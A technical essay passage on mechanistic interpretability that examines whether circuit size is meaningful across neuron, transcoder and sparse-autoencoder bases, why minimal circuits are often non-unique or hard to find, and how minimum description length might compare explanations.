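In another test, over 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first feature. This is encouraging, but the researchers point out that freezing the attention weights nearly guarantees agreement about direct effects. A better test is whether the graph predicts indirect effects, where one feature changes a second and the second changes a third. Any claim about the number of steps depends on these longer chains, where the replacement model is least accurate.

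The shorter graphs also appear to explain more. On one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues could trace 61% of the influence on the output back to the input tokens with the cross-layer transcoder, but only 37% with ordinary transcoders. The rest came from error terms. The two graphs explained almost the same share of the inputs to their important nodes, 80% and 78%, but unexplained influence accumulates with every link, so longer paths lose more. A rough check using the average path lengths from the capital-city prompt gives similar totals, since 0.80 to the power 2.3 is 0.60 and 0.78 to the power 3.7 is 0.40. Most of the apparent advantage could therefore come from the shorter paths, rather than being separate evidence that those paths are right.

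Both kinds of graph can miss steps that take place in attention. When Claude 3.5 Haiku answered a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traced its output, "B", to features on the "B" option. It did not show how the model identified 1945 as correct, because that step affected where the model attended, and the method treats attention patterns as fixed.

Transcoders also tend to split features. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during", and found no feature that was active on all of them. The features became narrower as the transcoder grew. To get a readable graph, the researchers grouped related features by hand, as Arora and colleagues did with neurons.

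In *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, the interpretability company Goodfire compares transcoder features with neurons whose role was already known. It trained a cross-layer transcoder on GPT-2 small and gave the model the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". Earlier research had found neurons that promote end years later than the start year and suppress earlier ones. Some features were much more specialised. One affected the prediction only when the start year was 1711, and another only for start years from 1706 to 1714. Goodfire suspects that many similar features cover other years. If so, the circuit for one prompt could be small even though the whole task requires many features to do what a few neurons do. But Goodfire chose the features using a single prompt, which may have favoured the specialised ones.

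### Animals and attributes

Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher, argues that there may be no single right list of features for a dictionary to find, even if every feature is a direction that the network reads. Bushnaq imagines a language model that represents 1,000 animals in a subspace of 50 dimensions. Each animal's direction is a mixture of 50 attribute directions in the same subspace, such as size and furriness. Unrelated directions in 50 dimensions overlap by only about 0.14 (1/√50), so a circuit can still pick out elephants. Some circuits read the elephant direction to look up facts about elephants, while others read the size direction, which the model also uses for houses and economies.

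An SAE represents each activation as a single sum of features. For an elephant, the sum can be the elephant feature alone or a mixture of the 50 attributes. Either one equals the whole activation, so including both at full strength would double it. Including both at half strength would give the right activation but the wrong connections, because a circuit that reads the elephant direction would appear to get half its input from the elephant feature and half from the attributes.

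The choice of dictionary then determines which behaviour looks simple:

| Dictionary | Inputs to the circuit for elephant facts | Inputs to the circuit for size |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 animals | 1 | up to 1,000 |
| 50 attributes | up to 50 | 1 |

Changing the dictionary reverses the order of the two behaviours' complexity, not just its scale. The effect is weaker on a single prompt, where only the animals mentioned are active. With one elephant in the text, the animal dictionary gives each circuit one input, while the attribute dictionary still gives the first circuit up to 50 inputs and the second only one. Identifying the subspace would not help either, because it contains both sets of directions and does not show which ones the circuits read.

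One could object that the attributes are the real units, since every animal is a mixture of them. Bushnaq replies that we could say the same of a network's neurons, since any feature is some mixture of them. If a circuit specifically detects elephants, describing it in terms of 50 attributes makes it needlessly hard to recognise. This is persuasive if such circuits exist. Bushnaq guesses that similar cases are common in language models, but the example is hypothetical and the argument shows only that they are possible.

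Transcoders avoid part of the problem because they do not have to reconstruct the activations they read, so one feature can detect elephants while another detects size. But if an earlier layer writes animals as units, a size feature will still have a separate connection to every animal. Bushnaq suggests instead splitting the network's weights into simple circuits first, and then seeing which directions each circuit reads and writes.

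## Once the basis is fixed, is there a single smallest circuit?

Suppose analysts agree to count neurons and agree on a test. They could still find different circuits of the same size. For example, imagine a network that answers "yes" when exactly one of two inputs, a and b, is on. It has four neurons, each with activation 1 or 0:

- N1 is active if at least one input is on.
- N2 is active if both are on.
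- N3 is active if only a is on.
- N4 is active if only b is on.

The network adds N1, N3 and N4, subtracts N2, and answers "yes" if the total is above 0.5. If we set ablated neurons to zero, N1 and N2 are enough to give the right answer every time, and so are N3 and N4. No single neuron or other pair is enough, so the minimum size is two. But two circuits have that size. They share no neurons and use different algorithms, "either but not both" for N1 and N2 and "only a or only b" for N3 and N4.

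### Networks small enough to check every circuit

Méloux and colleagues (2025) tested whether this happens in trained networks. According to Bayat Makou and colleagues, Méloux's team trained MLPs on Boolean functions like the one above, keeping the networks small enough to enumerate every candidate explanation. They compared two strategies. One is to find a circuit that reproduces the network's behaviour and then work out what it computes. The other is to start with an algorithm and look for parts of the network that correspond to its steps, so that changing a part affects the output just as changing the step would.

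Neither strategy gave a unique answer. Several circuits reproduced the behaviour without error, and a single circuit could have several valid interpretations. Starting with the algorithm instead produced several algorithms that matched the same network perfectly, and one algorithm could match several parts of it. The number of valid explanations grew sharply with the size of the network.

One reason a network can have several interpretations is that activations are numbers, while the steps of a Boolean algorithm are true or false. Suppose a neuron's activation is the number of its two inputs that are on. An analyst who treats any positive activation as true would call it an OR neuron, while one who treats only activations above 1.5 as true would call it an AND neuron.

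How much this matters depends on the purpose of the explanation. An analyst who only wants to predict or control the network can use any circuit that does so reliably. But if several algorithms pass the same test, passing it doesn't show that the network uses a particular one.

### How many neurons does it take to turn "Scar" into "Simba"?

In language models, researchers usually test one group of units without checking the alternatives. In a 2026 essay, Goodfire described a riddle about *The Lion King* that Qwen3-32B answers with "Scar". Removing 18 neurons changed the answer to "Simba" and reduced the probability of "Scar" to 0.24. Removing 18 random neurons from the same layers left that probability at 0.91. This is good evidence that the group matters, but not that all 18 neurons are needed or that no others would have the same effect.

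Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, studied these questions in three smaller models. In one prompt, the model had to name who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*, which requires getting from the film to Simba and then to Scar. Yavuz chose 12 neurons for each prompt and replaced their activations at the last token with those from a simpler prompt, such as one about who the film's main character is. In 28 of 32 cases, this made the model rank the intermediate answer ("Simba") above the final one, while replacing 12 random neurons never had this effect.

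Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. For the *Lion King* question, the smallest subset that changed the answer had four neurons in Qwen3-1.7B, seven in Gemma-3-1B and eight in Llama-3.2-1B. Across all the questions, the smallest subsets had between one and eight neurons. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer.

These subsets need not be separate mechanisms. Yavuz found that the neurons' effects roughly add up, so a subset changes the answer once its total effect exceeds the correct answer's lead. Suppose each of the 12 neurons reduces the lead by 1 logit. If the lead is 3.5, any four neurons are enough, which gives 495 smallest subsets, many of them with no neurons in common. If the lead is 7.5, any eight are enough, which again gives 495 smallest subsets, but any two share at least four neurons. Consistent with this, subsets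 with no overlap existed in 13 of 15 cases where the lead was below 4 logits, but in only 4 of 13 where it was larger. Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing some of the data, so the exact split is only suggestive.

A group of neurons can also seem essential without carrying information about the question. In a separate experiment, Yavuz asked Qwen3-0.6B to choose the right capital city from two options. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero cut the correct answer's lead by 27%, while random neurons had almost no effect. The selected neurons also affected reworded and new questions. But replacing their activations with those from other capital questions changed almost nothing, because the activations were nearly the same for every question, so the experiment gives no evidence that these neurons help the model distinguish Paris from Stockholm.

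The neurons in the *Lion King* experiment were more specific, with much less effect on unrelated two-step questions. But replacing their activations with those from an unrelated question also reduced the lead substantially, so part of the original effect was general disruption.

### Circuits with few edges in common

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched for different circuits for the same task. Their method learns which edges to keep and sets the rest to zero. After finding one circuit, it searches again with a penalty for reusing that circuit's edges. For the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2, it found two circuits with 1,158 and 1,289 edges. Both always preferred the right name, but they shared only 96 edges, or 4.1% of the distinct edges in the two circuits combined.

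This overlap is twice what we would expect by chance, even with a penalty for overlap, since two random circuits of these sizes would share about 46 edges. Chen and colleagues nevertheless describe it as close to chance. The ablations also suggest that the shared edges matter. Removing the first circuit from the model leaves over 90% of the second one's edges in place, but accuracy falls to 46%, about what guessing between two names would give. In the four-neuron network above, by contrast, removing either pair leaves the other working.

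The same pattern appeared in 20 runs of the search. The circuits averaged about 930 edges, and only 11 edges were in all of them, though 20 random circuits of this size would almost certainly have no edge in common. Those 11 edges alone gave over 90% accuracy, and just three of them gave 86.7%. The three form a path from the input through the first MLP layer to one attention head and then to the output.

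However, no single edge in this path is essential. Removing any one edge from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, while removing any two reduced it to about 31%. When Chen and colleagues banned all three edges, the search found no good circuit for the whole task, but it did find good circuits when they separated the prompts by the order of the names. So whether these edges look essential depends on whether the analyst treats the prompts as one task or two.

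Other search methods also gave unstable results. Conmy and colleagues' method removes edges one at a time, and changing the order in which it visited the heads in each layer changed the circuit. Under resampling, the circuits had an average of 353 edges, of which only 174 appeared every time. A stricter test made a third method more consistent. The least similar pair of circuits shared 6% of their edges when circuits only had to choose the right name, and 34% when they had to match the model's probabilities for every possible next word. Some of the variety therefore arises because the usual test is easy to pass.

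Chen and colleagues argue that variety is inevitable in large networks. If each edge adds a certain amount to the right answer's lead, many different sets of edges will have nearly the same total. There are about 17 trillion ways to choose 10 edges from 100. If their totals all fall within a range of 100 logits, each of the 100,000 intervals of 0.001 logits in that range will contain over 100 million sets on average. This argument is strongest for a single prompt, because for a whole task the same set of edges has to work on every prompt, which rules out many coincidences.

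### Redundancy and self-repair

Redundancy can produce many smallest circuits even when the mechanism is simple. Suppose a behaviour takes five steps, and each step has its own set of three interchangeable heads, any one of which can perform it. There are then 3⁵ = 243 smallest circuits, each with five heads. Two of them chosen at random share fewer than two heads on average, and no head is in all of them, yet they all carry out the same five steps.

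Some redundancy appears only after damage, as with the eight backup heads in the Mary-and-John circuit. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu et al., 2026) reports that removing these backups together with the three main name-copying heads has 1.9 times the effect of removing each head alone, summed over the heads.

Gong and colleagues prove that a completely dormant backup can have the same activation, gradient and ablation effect in the intact model as a unit that does nothing, so the usual scores do not reveal it. They therefore measure each head's effect before and after removing the main heads, and rank heads by how much the effect grows. This ranked a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score from the intact model. Removing other sets of three heads did similar damage but did not reveal the backups, so damage alone does not explain the result.

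Self-repair can occur without a backup switching on. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that part of it comes from heads that already push against the right answer in the intact model. Suppose the main heads add 3 logits to the right name's lead, an opposing head responds to them by subtracting 1, and other heads add 1, for a total of 3. If we ablate the main heads, the opposing head stops subtracting, so the lead falls to 1 instead of 0. No new unit has taken over, although the result looks like compensation. Normalisation can have a similar effect, because removing a large contribution shortens the residual vector, and dividing by the shorter length amplifies what remains.

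Chen and colleagues say their alternative circuits differ from backups because they are active when the model runs normally. Their tests don't quite establish this, because a circuit that can do the task when every other edge is set to zero may contribute little when the whole network is running.

### Do different inputs use different mechanisms?

Analysts often compare circuits from different inputs and treat different parts as evidence of different mechanisms. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested this inference with their copying task, in which a model sees a sequence of words, then the start of the same sequence again, and has to continue it. They extracted separate circuits for common and rare words. In Pythia-1.4b, circuits for words of different frequency shared 37% of their edges on average. But circuits from different samples of equally common words shared only 39%, so changing the word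 frequency altered the circuit little more than repeating the search with a new sample did.

The circuits also worked on each other's inputs. Adding edges found for only one frequency helped with other frequencies 81% to 97% as much as with that one, depending on the model. In Pythia-1.4b, the edges found in all five conditions recovered only 14% of the full circuits' accuracy, while those found in at least three recovered nearly all of it. This fits the example of interchangeable heads, where the circuits work in the same way but no head is in all of them.

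To check that their tests could detect a real difference, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and recall a memorised answer after another. The tests found separate mechanisms in these transformers, so finding none in Pythia is fairly good evidence that it copies common and rare words in the same way.

The opposite mistake is to treat one circuit as one mechanism. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) mixed addition problems with questions about which object was in which box. In Llama 3.1, the addition circuit had a faithfulness of −0.17 on the box questions, and the box circuit had a faithfulness of 0.12 on addition. Yet a circuit found on the mixture scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the box questions. Most of its edges were also in one or both of the separate circuits.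 All these circuits kept 5% of the model's edges, so the mixture could not be detected from circuit size.

Rai and colleagues found signs of the same problem within single tasks. They compared 136 pairs of task variants, such as box questions about the first object and about the eighth. In 43 pairs, each variant's circuit worked on the other variant. Only one circuit transferred in 86 pairs, and neither did in 7. One-way transfer is ambiguous because one circuit may contain the other. The seven pairs that failed in both directions are better evidence of different mechanisms. Their circuits shared a median of 45% of their edges, compared with 54% for pairs that transferred in both directions, so overlap was a weak guide to whether circuits were interchangeable.

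One proposal is to group the examples by which edges have high attribution scores on each one, then find a circuit for each group. The groups are treated as hypotheses, which are tested by checking whether each circuit works on the other groups' examples. This could make circuit sizes more meaningful, since a circuit for a mixed set of prompts may be large only because it combines several small ones.

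### Why reported sizes are upper bounds

Yavuz could test every subset of 12 neurons, but the 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small have about 2 × 10⁴³ subsets. Researchers therefore use shortcuts, which can miss the smallest circuit even in the four-neuron network. Suppose an analyst tests N2 first. Removing it makes the network wrongly answer "yes" when both inputs are on, so the analyst keeps it. The analyst then removes N1 without harm, finds that N3 and N4 are both necessary, and stops with three neurons. N2 is now unnecessary, but a one-pass search doesn't test it again.

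Repeating the search until no single unit can go would fix this case, but not every case. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish four meanings of "minimal", using a network with six units. The output is 1 if an odd number of units are 1, so two identical units cancel out. One unit copies input b, two copy input a, two are 1 when a and b differ (written d), and one is always 0. The whole network therefore outputs b:

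| Kind of circuit | Requirement | Example | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one of the units breaks it | b, a, a, d, d | 5 |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single unit breaks it | b, a, a | 3 |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any unit or group of units breaks it | a, d | 2 |
| Cardinally minimal | No smaller circuit works | b | 1 |

Removing any one unit from the three-unit circuit breaks it, because this either removes b or leaves one copy of a unmatched. Removing both copies of a, however, leaves a circuit that works.

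No known method is guaranteed to find the smallest circuit efficiently. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether an MLP has a circuit below a given size that reproduces its output on a single input. An efficient method for every case would therefore also solve a large class of problems for which nobody has found one. Requiring the circuit to work on every possible input puts the problem in a class thought to be harder still. Under standard assumptions, no efficient method can even guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the minimum. Counting the circuits that work is also intractable in general.

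These results concern the worst case, and trained networks could be easier, though Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far suggests otherwise. They also show that quasi-minimal circuits are easy to find, and suggest that methods like Conmy and colleagues' are well suited to finding them. These circuits can contain many unnecessary units.

A reported circuit size is an upper bound on the size of the smallest circuit that passes the same test, which could be much smaller. To find lower bounds, Hadad and colleagues look for groups of units whose removal breaks the behaviour. If adding units to a faithful circuit never breaks it, every faithful circuit must contain at least one unit from each such group. Three groups with no units in common would then mean that the circuit has at least three units. By this reasoning, Yavuz's finding that several separate groups of neurons can each change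 an answer is a reason to expect a larger circuit.

The condition about adding units often fails under ordinary tests. In the four-neuron network, adding N1 to N3 and N4 breaks a working circuit. Hadad and colleagues described stricter tests that satisfy the condition and applied them to small image classifiers. Some of the circuits they found matched the lower bound on size, which proves that no smaller circuit would pass. But the method relies on verification software that cannot yet handle large models. If researchers report a 200-neuron circuit for one task in a language model and a 300-neuron circuit for another, the second task could still have the smaller minimum, unless the search came about equally close to the minimum on both.

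## Can description length choose between bases?

Description length counts the bits needed to specify a whole explanation, including its dictionary, so a custom entry that shrinks a circuit to one node adds its own bits to the total. It might also allow fair comparisons between circuits made of different units, such as neurons and features, because it measures them all in bits.

Jorma Rissanen developed the minimum description length (MDL) principle in statistics from 1978 onwards. It treats learning as data compression, because any regularity in data allows a shorter description. Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, gives the example of a 10,000-bit string that repeats 0001. A one-line program can print that string, but the shortest program that prints the results of 10,000 coin tosses is almost certain to be about as long as the results.

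In its simplest form, the principle uses a two-part code. To describe data D with a hypothesis H, we add two lengths:

L(H) + L(D | H)

Description length is the number of bits needed to state the hypothesis plus the number needed to state the data given the hypothesis, which mostly means stating its errors. Suppose we fit a curve to ten points, and each coefficient takes 10 bits. A straight line has two coefficients, which take 20 bits, and its errors take another 80. A cubic has four coefficients, which take 40 bits, and its errors take 30. A ninth-degree polynomial goes through every point, so it has no errors, but its ten coefficients take 100 bits. The totals are 100, 70 and 100 bits, so we choose the cubic.

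For a neural network, the data can be a layer's activations and the hypothesis a dictionary of features. For each input, we have to state which features are active, how strong they are, and what error remains.

### What an active unit costs

A count of active units leaves out the bits needed to identify those units, encode their values, and describe the dictionary. For example, in an MLP layer the size of those in Llama 3.1 8B, with 14,336 neurons and 4,096 output coordinates, one analyst might describe each input with 200 active neurons, and another with 50 features from a dictionary of 131,072.

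Picking out one of M possibilities takes log₂ M bits. The number of ways to choose 200 neurons from 14,336 is about 2 to the power 1,514, so naming the set takes 1,514 bits. If each value takes 8 bits, the costs are:

| | 200 neurons | 50 features |
|---|---|---|
| Naming the active units | 1,514 bits | 636 bits |
| Stating their values | 1,600 bits | 400 bits |
| Total per input | 3,114 bits | 1,036 bits |
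| Dictionary, sent once | none | 4.3 billion bits |

There are a quarter as many features to list, but listing them takes a third as many bits, because naming an entry in a longer list takes more bits. The dictionary contains 131,072 × 4,096 numbers of 8 bits each, or about 4.3 billion bits. Since the features save about 2,080 bits per input, they save more bits than the dictionary takes up only after about two million inputs.

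Researchers often test a behaviour on a few hundred prompts. Over 300 prompts, the features save about 620,000 bits, but describing the dictionary takes nearly 7,000 times that many bits. A defender of dictionaries can fairly reply that the same dictionary serves many other behaviours, so its description length should be divided among them. But then the saving comes from using the dictionary across the whole model, and a small circuit for one behaviour is weak evidence that the dictionary is worth having.

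The analyst could instead send only the entries that the behaviour needs. If the behaviour uses the same 50 features on every prompt, their directions take 1.6 million bits. Both analysts now need to name their units only once, so each prompt needs 1,600 bits for the neurons' values or 400 for the features' values. The total description is shorter with features after about 1,400 prompts.

So far we haven't counted the bits for the neurons' output directions, because we assumed the receiver already has the model's weights. Without that assumption, the description must also include a direction of 4,096 numbers for each neuron, which adds 6.6 million bits for 200 neurons. The 50 features then have the shorter description from the first prompt onward, so which circuit is shorter to describe depends on what we assume the receiver knows.

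We can do the same calculation for the circuits that Li and Subramani found in Gemma-2-2B, which averaged 226 features or 2,242 neurons. Naming the features takes about 2,800 bits and naming the neurons about 18,300, so the gap shrinks from ten-fold in units to less than seven-fold in bits. Suppose we leave out the model's weights and record each unit's value on each prompt in 8 bits. Describing the 226 feature directions then takes 4.2 million bits, and using features instead of neurons saves that many bits after about 260 prompts. If we had to describe the whole dictionary, it would take nearly 490,000 prompts. Li and Subramani also tried dictionaries four times as wide, which adds only two bits to the name of each feature but quadruples the number of bits needed to describe the full dictionary.

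These sums still omit the errors. As a rough rule, if the error in one dimension has variance λ and we can tolerate a variance of δ, correcting it takes ½ log₂(λ/δ) bits. Suppose the neurons' error in the Llama-sized example is tolerable, while the features' error has twice the tolerable variance in each of the 4,096 dimensions. The correction then takes half a bit per dimension, or 2,048 bits per input, which cancels almost all of the reduction in bits. Li and Subramani's dictionaries also left large errors, which could matter just as much.

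### Description length for sparse autoencoders

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, gave the first full account of SAEs in these terms. They imagine sending a network's activations to a friend, first as feature strengths and then as a decoder that turns the strengths back into activations. With L₀ active features out of D, and B bits for each strength, the cost per input is at most about

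L₀ × (B + log₂ D)

This calculation encodes the features one by one, so it slightly overstates the description length. For the 50 features above, it gives 1,250 bits instead of 1,036. It also omits the decoder, because the decoder takes a fixed number of bits while the bits for the strengths grow with the data. Omitting it is reasonable for a dictionary used on billions of tokens, but not for one used on a few hundred prompts.

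Ayonrinde and colleagues applied the formula to an SAE for GPT-2 with 25,000 features, of which about 65 are active at a time. With 7 bits per strength, each token takes 1,405 bits, compared with 5,376 for sending the 768 activations directly. They acknowledge that this comparison is biased towards the SAE, which recovers only 93% of the variance. Including the decoder would add 154 million bits at 8 bits per number, but the savings per token would offset that within about 39,000 tokens.

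Their other comparison is with an extreme dictionary that has one entry for every possible sequence of 128 tokens, so only one feature is ever active. They give its description length as 13,993 bits per token, but this multiplies two terms that their formula adds. Adding them gives about 2,006 bits. That is still longer than the SAE's description length but shorter than that of the raw activations, even though the dictionary is just a gigantic lookup table. The formula does not penalize this because it ignores the size of the decoder.

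A short description can also be unreadable, as a compressed file is. Ayonrinde and colleagues therefore require "independent additivity", meaning that the explanation of several features together is roughly the sum of their separate explanations. Otherwise a reader would have to study how the features interact, and 25,000 features form over 300 million pairs. An ordinary SAE meets the requirement because its decoder adds the features' directions.

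They tested the principle on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They trained SAEs of different widths until all had the same reconstruction error, then measured how many bits each needed to encode its feature strengths. Narrow SAEs used many features per image, and the features looked like dots or small fragments. The widest used few features per image, but these looked like whole digits copied from the data, and identifying them took more bits. The shortest description came from an SAE of intermediate width, whose features resembled pen strokes that could appear in several digits.

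This is a good result for description length, because minimising the number of active features would have led to the memorised digits. But the researchers judged the features by eye, and a human preference for strokes is not evidence that a network uses them. Their description length also covered only the feature strengths, not the dictionary of features. Each feature is an image of 784 pixels, so including the dictionary would have shifted the optimum towards narrower SAEs.

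### When fewer features need more bits

Fewest active features and shortest description can also disagree about feature splitting. Suppose A and B are each present on 10% of inputs. One dictionary has a feature for each. Another has three features, for A alone, B alone and both together, so at most one is ever active. Ayonrinde and colleagues compare such dictionaries by adding up the bits needed to say whether each feature is on. Two cases illustrate the result:

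| | A and B independent | A and B usually together |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs with both | 1% | 8% |
| Active features on average, two-feature dictionary | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Active features on average, three-feature dictionary | 0.19 | 0.12 |
| Bits, two-feature dictionary | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Bits, three-feature dictionary | 0.95 | 0.69 |

The three-feature dictionary always has fewer active features, but its description is shorter only when A and B tend to occur together. Choosing dictionaries by description length would therefore avoid some of the "blue square" features that SAE training favours.

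However, the deciding factor is how often A and B occur together in the data. If most squares in the training images were blue, description length would favour a "blue square" feature even in a network whose later layers use colour and shape separately.

The result also depends on describing each feature separately, as if the features were independent. Both dictionaries distinguish the same four cases (neither, A, B, or both), so a code that used the relations between features would need the same number of bits for either dictionary (0.94 in the first column and 0.68 in the second). Describing features separately is sensible for explanations that people have to read, but that rule comes from the readers' needs rather than from the network.

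Relaxing the rule slightly changes the preferred dictionary again. Ayonrinde and colleagues suggest sending the value of a "bird" feature only when "animal" is active. If 20% of inputs contain an animal and half of those are birds, this takes an average of 0.92 bits per input, compared with 0.94 for separate "bird" and "other animal" features. The "animal" and "bird" dictionary therefore has the shorter description, even though it averages 0.3 active features per input instead of 0.2.

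### What later work made of it

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, place this work within a general theory of what makes an explanation good. They distinguish parsimony, the number of things an explanation mentions, from conciseness, the number of bits it takes. Circuit size measures parsimony, and they warn that parsimony can count a very complex entity the same as a very simple one. They say that description length limits unwanted feature splitting, gives a principled way to choose a dictionary's width, and makes the explanation in terms of features unique. The uniqueness claim seems too strong, since it assumes that everyone uses the same code. They also write that the right measure of simplicity is still an open question for interpretability.

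Later researchers have again included the dictionary in the total description length. *On the Sparsity-Storage-Accuracy Tradeoff in Parsimoniously Activated Dictionary Learning* (2026) penalizes each dictionary entry that is ever used, as well as the error and the active features, and interprets the three penalties as code lengths. Others have applied description length to objects other than activations, such as the weights in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) or formal proofs about a model's accuracy.

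The most complete calculation so far is by Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*. They asked whether a feature should be a single direction or a block of several directions that switch on together. Reconstruction error can't decide this, because it falls whenever the dictionary grows, more blocks are active or the blocks get larger. They therefore added up four costs for each activation:

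L = log₂(G choose k) + L(strengths) + L(error) + L(dictionary) / N

Here k of the G blocks are active, and N is the number of tokens that share the dictionary. Blocks save bits because one name covers several directions. Naming 16 of 8,192 three-direction blocks takes 164 bits, while naming 48 of 24,576 separate directions takes 497. But every direction in an active block needs a value, even if that value is close to zero.

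To justify their choice of tolerated error, they degraded the activations of DINOv3, an image model, until its performance suffered. Image classification worked almost as well with 80% of the variance intact, while depth estimation needed about 90%. At the 80% level, one type of block dictionary had its shortest descriptions with two to four directions per block, and beat single directions at every dictionary size and sparsity level tested.

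But the best block size varied with the type of dictionary. For a second type it was between one and three, so single directions were sometimes best. Fel and colleagues note that the minima were shallow, and they rely only on the general advantage of blocks over single directions. That advantage is decent evidence that many concepts in this model take up more than one dimension, but it doesn't settle how many units the model has.

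Blocks can also greatly change a count. In InceptionV1, an older image classifier, different neurons respond to curves at different orientations, and SAE features divide the orientations more finely. A single 16-dimensional block covered all the orientations. Fel and colleagues call the large number of SAE features here an artefact of the method. An analyst could count many neurons, many features or one block, but specifying where an activation lies within the block still takes bits.

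### Does the choice of language matter in the end?

A theorem from the 1960s limits how far descriptions in different languages can differ in length. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length of the shortest program that prints it. This obviously depends on the programming language. But for any two general-purpose languages,

|K₁(x) − K₂(x)| ≤ C

where, as *Algorithmic information theory* (2008) explains, C depends on the two languages but not on x. This is the invariance theorem. To prove it, we write an interpreter for the second language in the first. Any program in the second language then works in the first if we put the interpreter in front of it, so K₁(x) is at most K₂(x) plus the interpreter's length. The same argument works in reverse.

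The constant is thus the length of the interpreter that translates between the two languages. If the interpreter takes 100,000 bits, it hardly matters for a string whose shortest program takes a billion. For short strings it can matter more than anything else, and *LT^2C^2* (2013) calls the choice of machine a "fundamental problem" in such cases. According to *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008), Kolmogorov expected reasonable languages to agree to within hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands, but the theorem does not define "reasonable". *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) describes how any chosen string can be made to look simple by copying an existing language and adding a rule that one very short program prints that string. The one-node trick does the same thing with a dictionary instead of a language.

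To translate from neurons to features, we need the dictionary, which takes 4.3 billion bits in the Llama-sized example. The neuron description of 300 prompts takes only about 930,000 bits. The theorem's constant is therefore over 4,000 times as large as the description itself, so the theorem gives no useful limit on how much the two descriptions can differ in length.

The theorem also compares the shortest possible programs, which no algorithm can find in general. Interpretability researchers use much more limited languages, such as lists of active features, and a description in one such language may have no translation in another.

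### Gate sets and parity

Theoretical computer science has a similar result for circuits of logic gates. A set of gates is complete if it can compute every Boolean function. If two complete sets are finite, we can build each gate in one set from a fixed number of gates in the other, so translating a circuit from one set to the other multiplies its size by at most a constant.

The standard example is parity, which is 1 if an odd number of inputs are 1. An XOR gate computes the parity of two bits, so the parity of n bits takes n − 1 XOR gates. Without XOR, three other gates can replace each XOR gate, since "exactly one" means "at least one, and not both". *Simplifier* (Averkov, Emdin and colleagues, 2025) gives the totals as n − 1 with XOR and 3(n − 1) without, if negation is free.

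*Lower Bounds for the Size of Nondeterministic Circuits* (2015) proves that no circuit without XOR can be smaller. In the smallest circuit, some input must feed at least two gates. If it fed only one, fixing that gate's other input could stop it from affecting the output, but parity depends on every input. Fixing the input that feeds at least two gates at the right value makes at least three gates redundant and leaves a circuit for the parity of the remaining bits, or for its opposite. Each input beyond the first therefore adds at least three gates.

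Changing the basis can reverse which of two tasks needs more gates, even if it changes each gate count by at most a factor of three. With XOR, computing the parity of 100 bits takes 99 gates, while checking whether 200 bits are all 1 takes 199. Without XOR, parity takes 297 gates and the other task still takes 199. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) make a similar point about minimum description length in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*. The shortest rule that fits the data can differ between two languages, even if rules in one are never more than a constant factor longer than in the other.

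The constant-factor guarantee also requires gates with a fixed number of inputs and the freedom to add layers. Without these conditions, the choice of gates can matter far more. If every circuit must be an AND of ORs, and each gate can take any number of inputs, computing the parity of n bits takes 2ⁿ⁻¹ ORs. A larger fixed number of layers reduces the number of gates needed, but mathematicians proved in the 1980s that the number of AND and OR gates still grows faster than any power of n. A single XOR gate that takes any number of inputs can compute parity by itself.

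Neurons are more like threshold gates, which add up weighted inputs and fire above a set level. These can compute parity in two layers. One gate fires if at least one input is on, another if at least two are, and so on, and the output gate alternately adds and subtracts them. For 20 bits, the sizes are:

| Gates allowed | Circuit size for the parity of 20 bits |
|---|---|
| XOR, any number of inputs | 1 |
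| Two-input gates, including XOR | 19 |
| Threshold gates, two layers | 21 |
| Two-input gates, without XOR | 57 |
| AND of ORs | 524,288 ORs |

Explanations of neural networks are usually restricted in comparable ways. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, and an analyst normally has to express each activation as a sum of features, without intermediate calculations. So we can't assume that two dictionaries will give circuits of similar size. In Bushnaq's example, the circuit for size had one input when the features were attributes and up to 1,000 when they were animals. No result about finite gate sets rules out such a gap.

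### Can we choose the code on principle?

An analyst can design a code that gives a favourite explanation a short description, but only by leaving fewer short descriptions for others. Yang and colleagues explain that at most 2ᵏ rules can have descriptions of k bits or fewer, provided that no description is the beginning of another. A short description of a behaviour is therefore informative if the analyst fixed the code before looking at the behaviours. This is a good reason to distrust a dictionary designed around a single task.

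Grünwald also acknowledges that the two-part code risks being arbitrary, since a hypothesis can be long in one code and short in another. The remedy, known as refined MDL, replaces the cost of stating a particular hypothesis with a measure of how many distinguishable patterns its whole family can fit. For example, two laws in psychology relate the brightness people perceive to the intensity of light:

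y = axᵇ

y = a ln(x + b)

Both laws have two adjustable parameters, a and b. But when researchers generated small noisy samples from the second law, the first fitted them better 67% of the time. The first law is more flexible, even though it has the same number of parameters. Refined MDL gives it a larger penalty for this flexibility, however we write the formulas.

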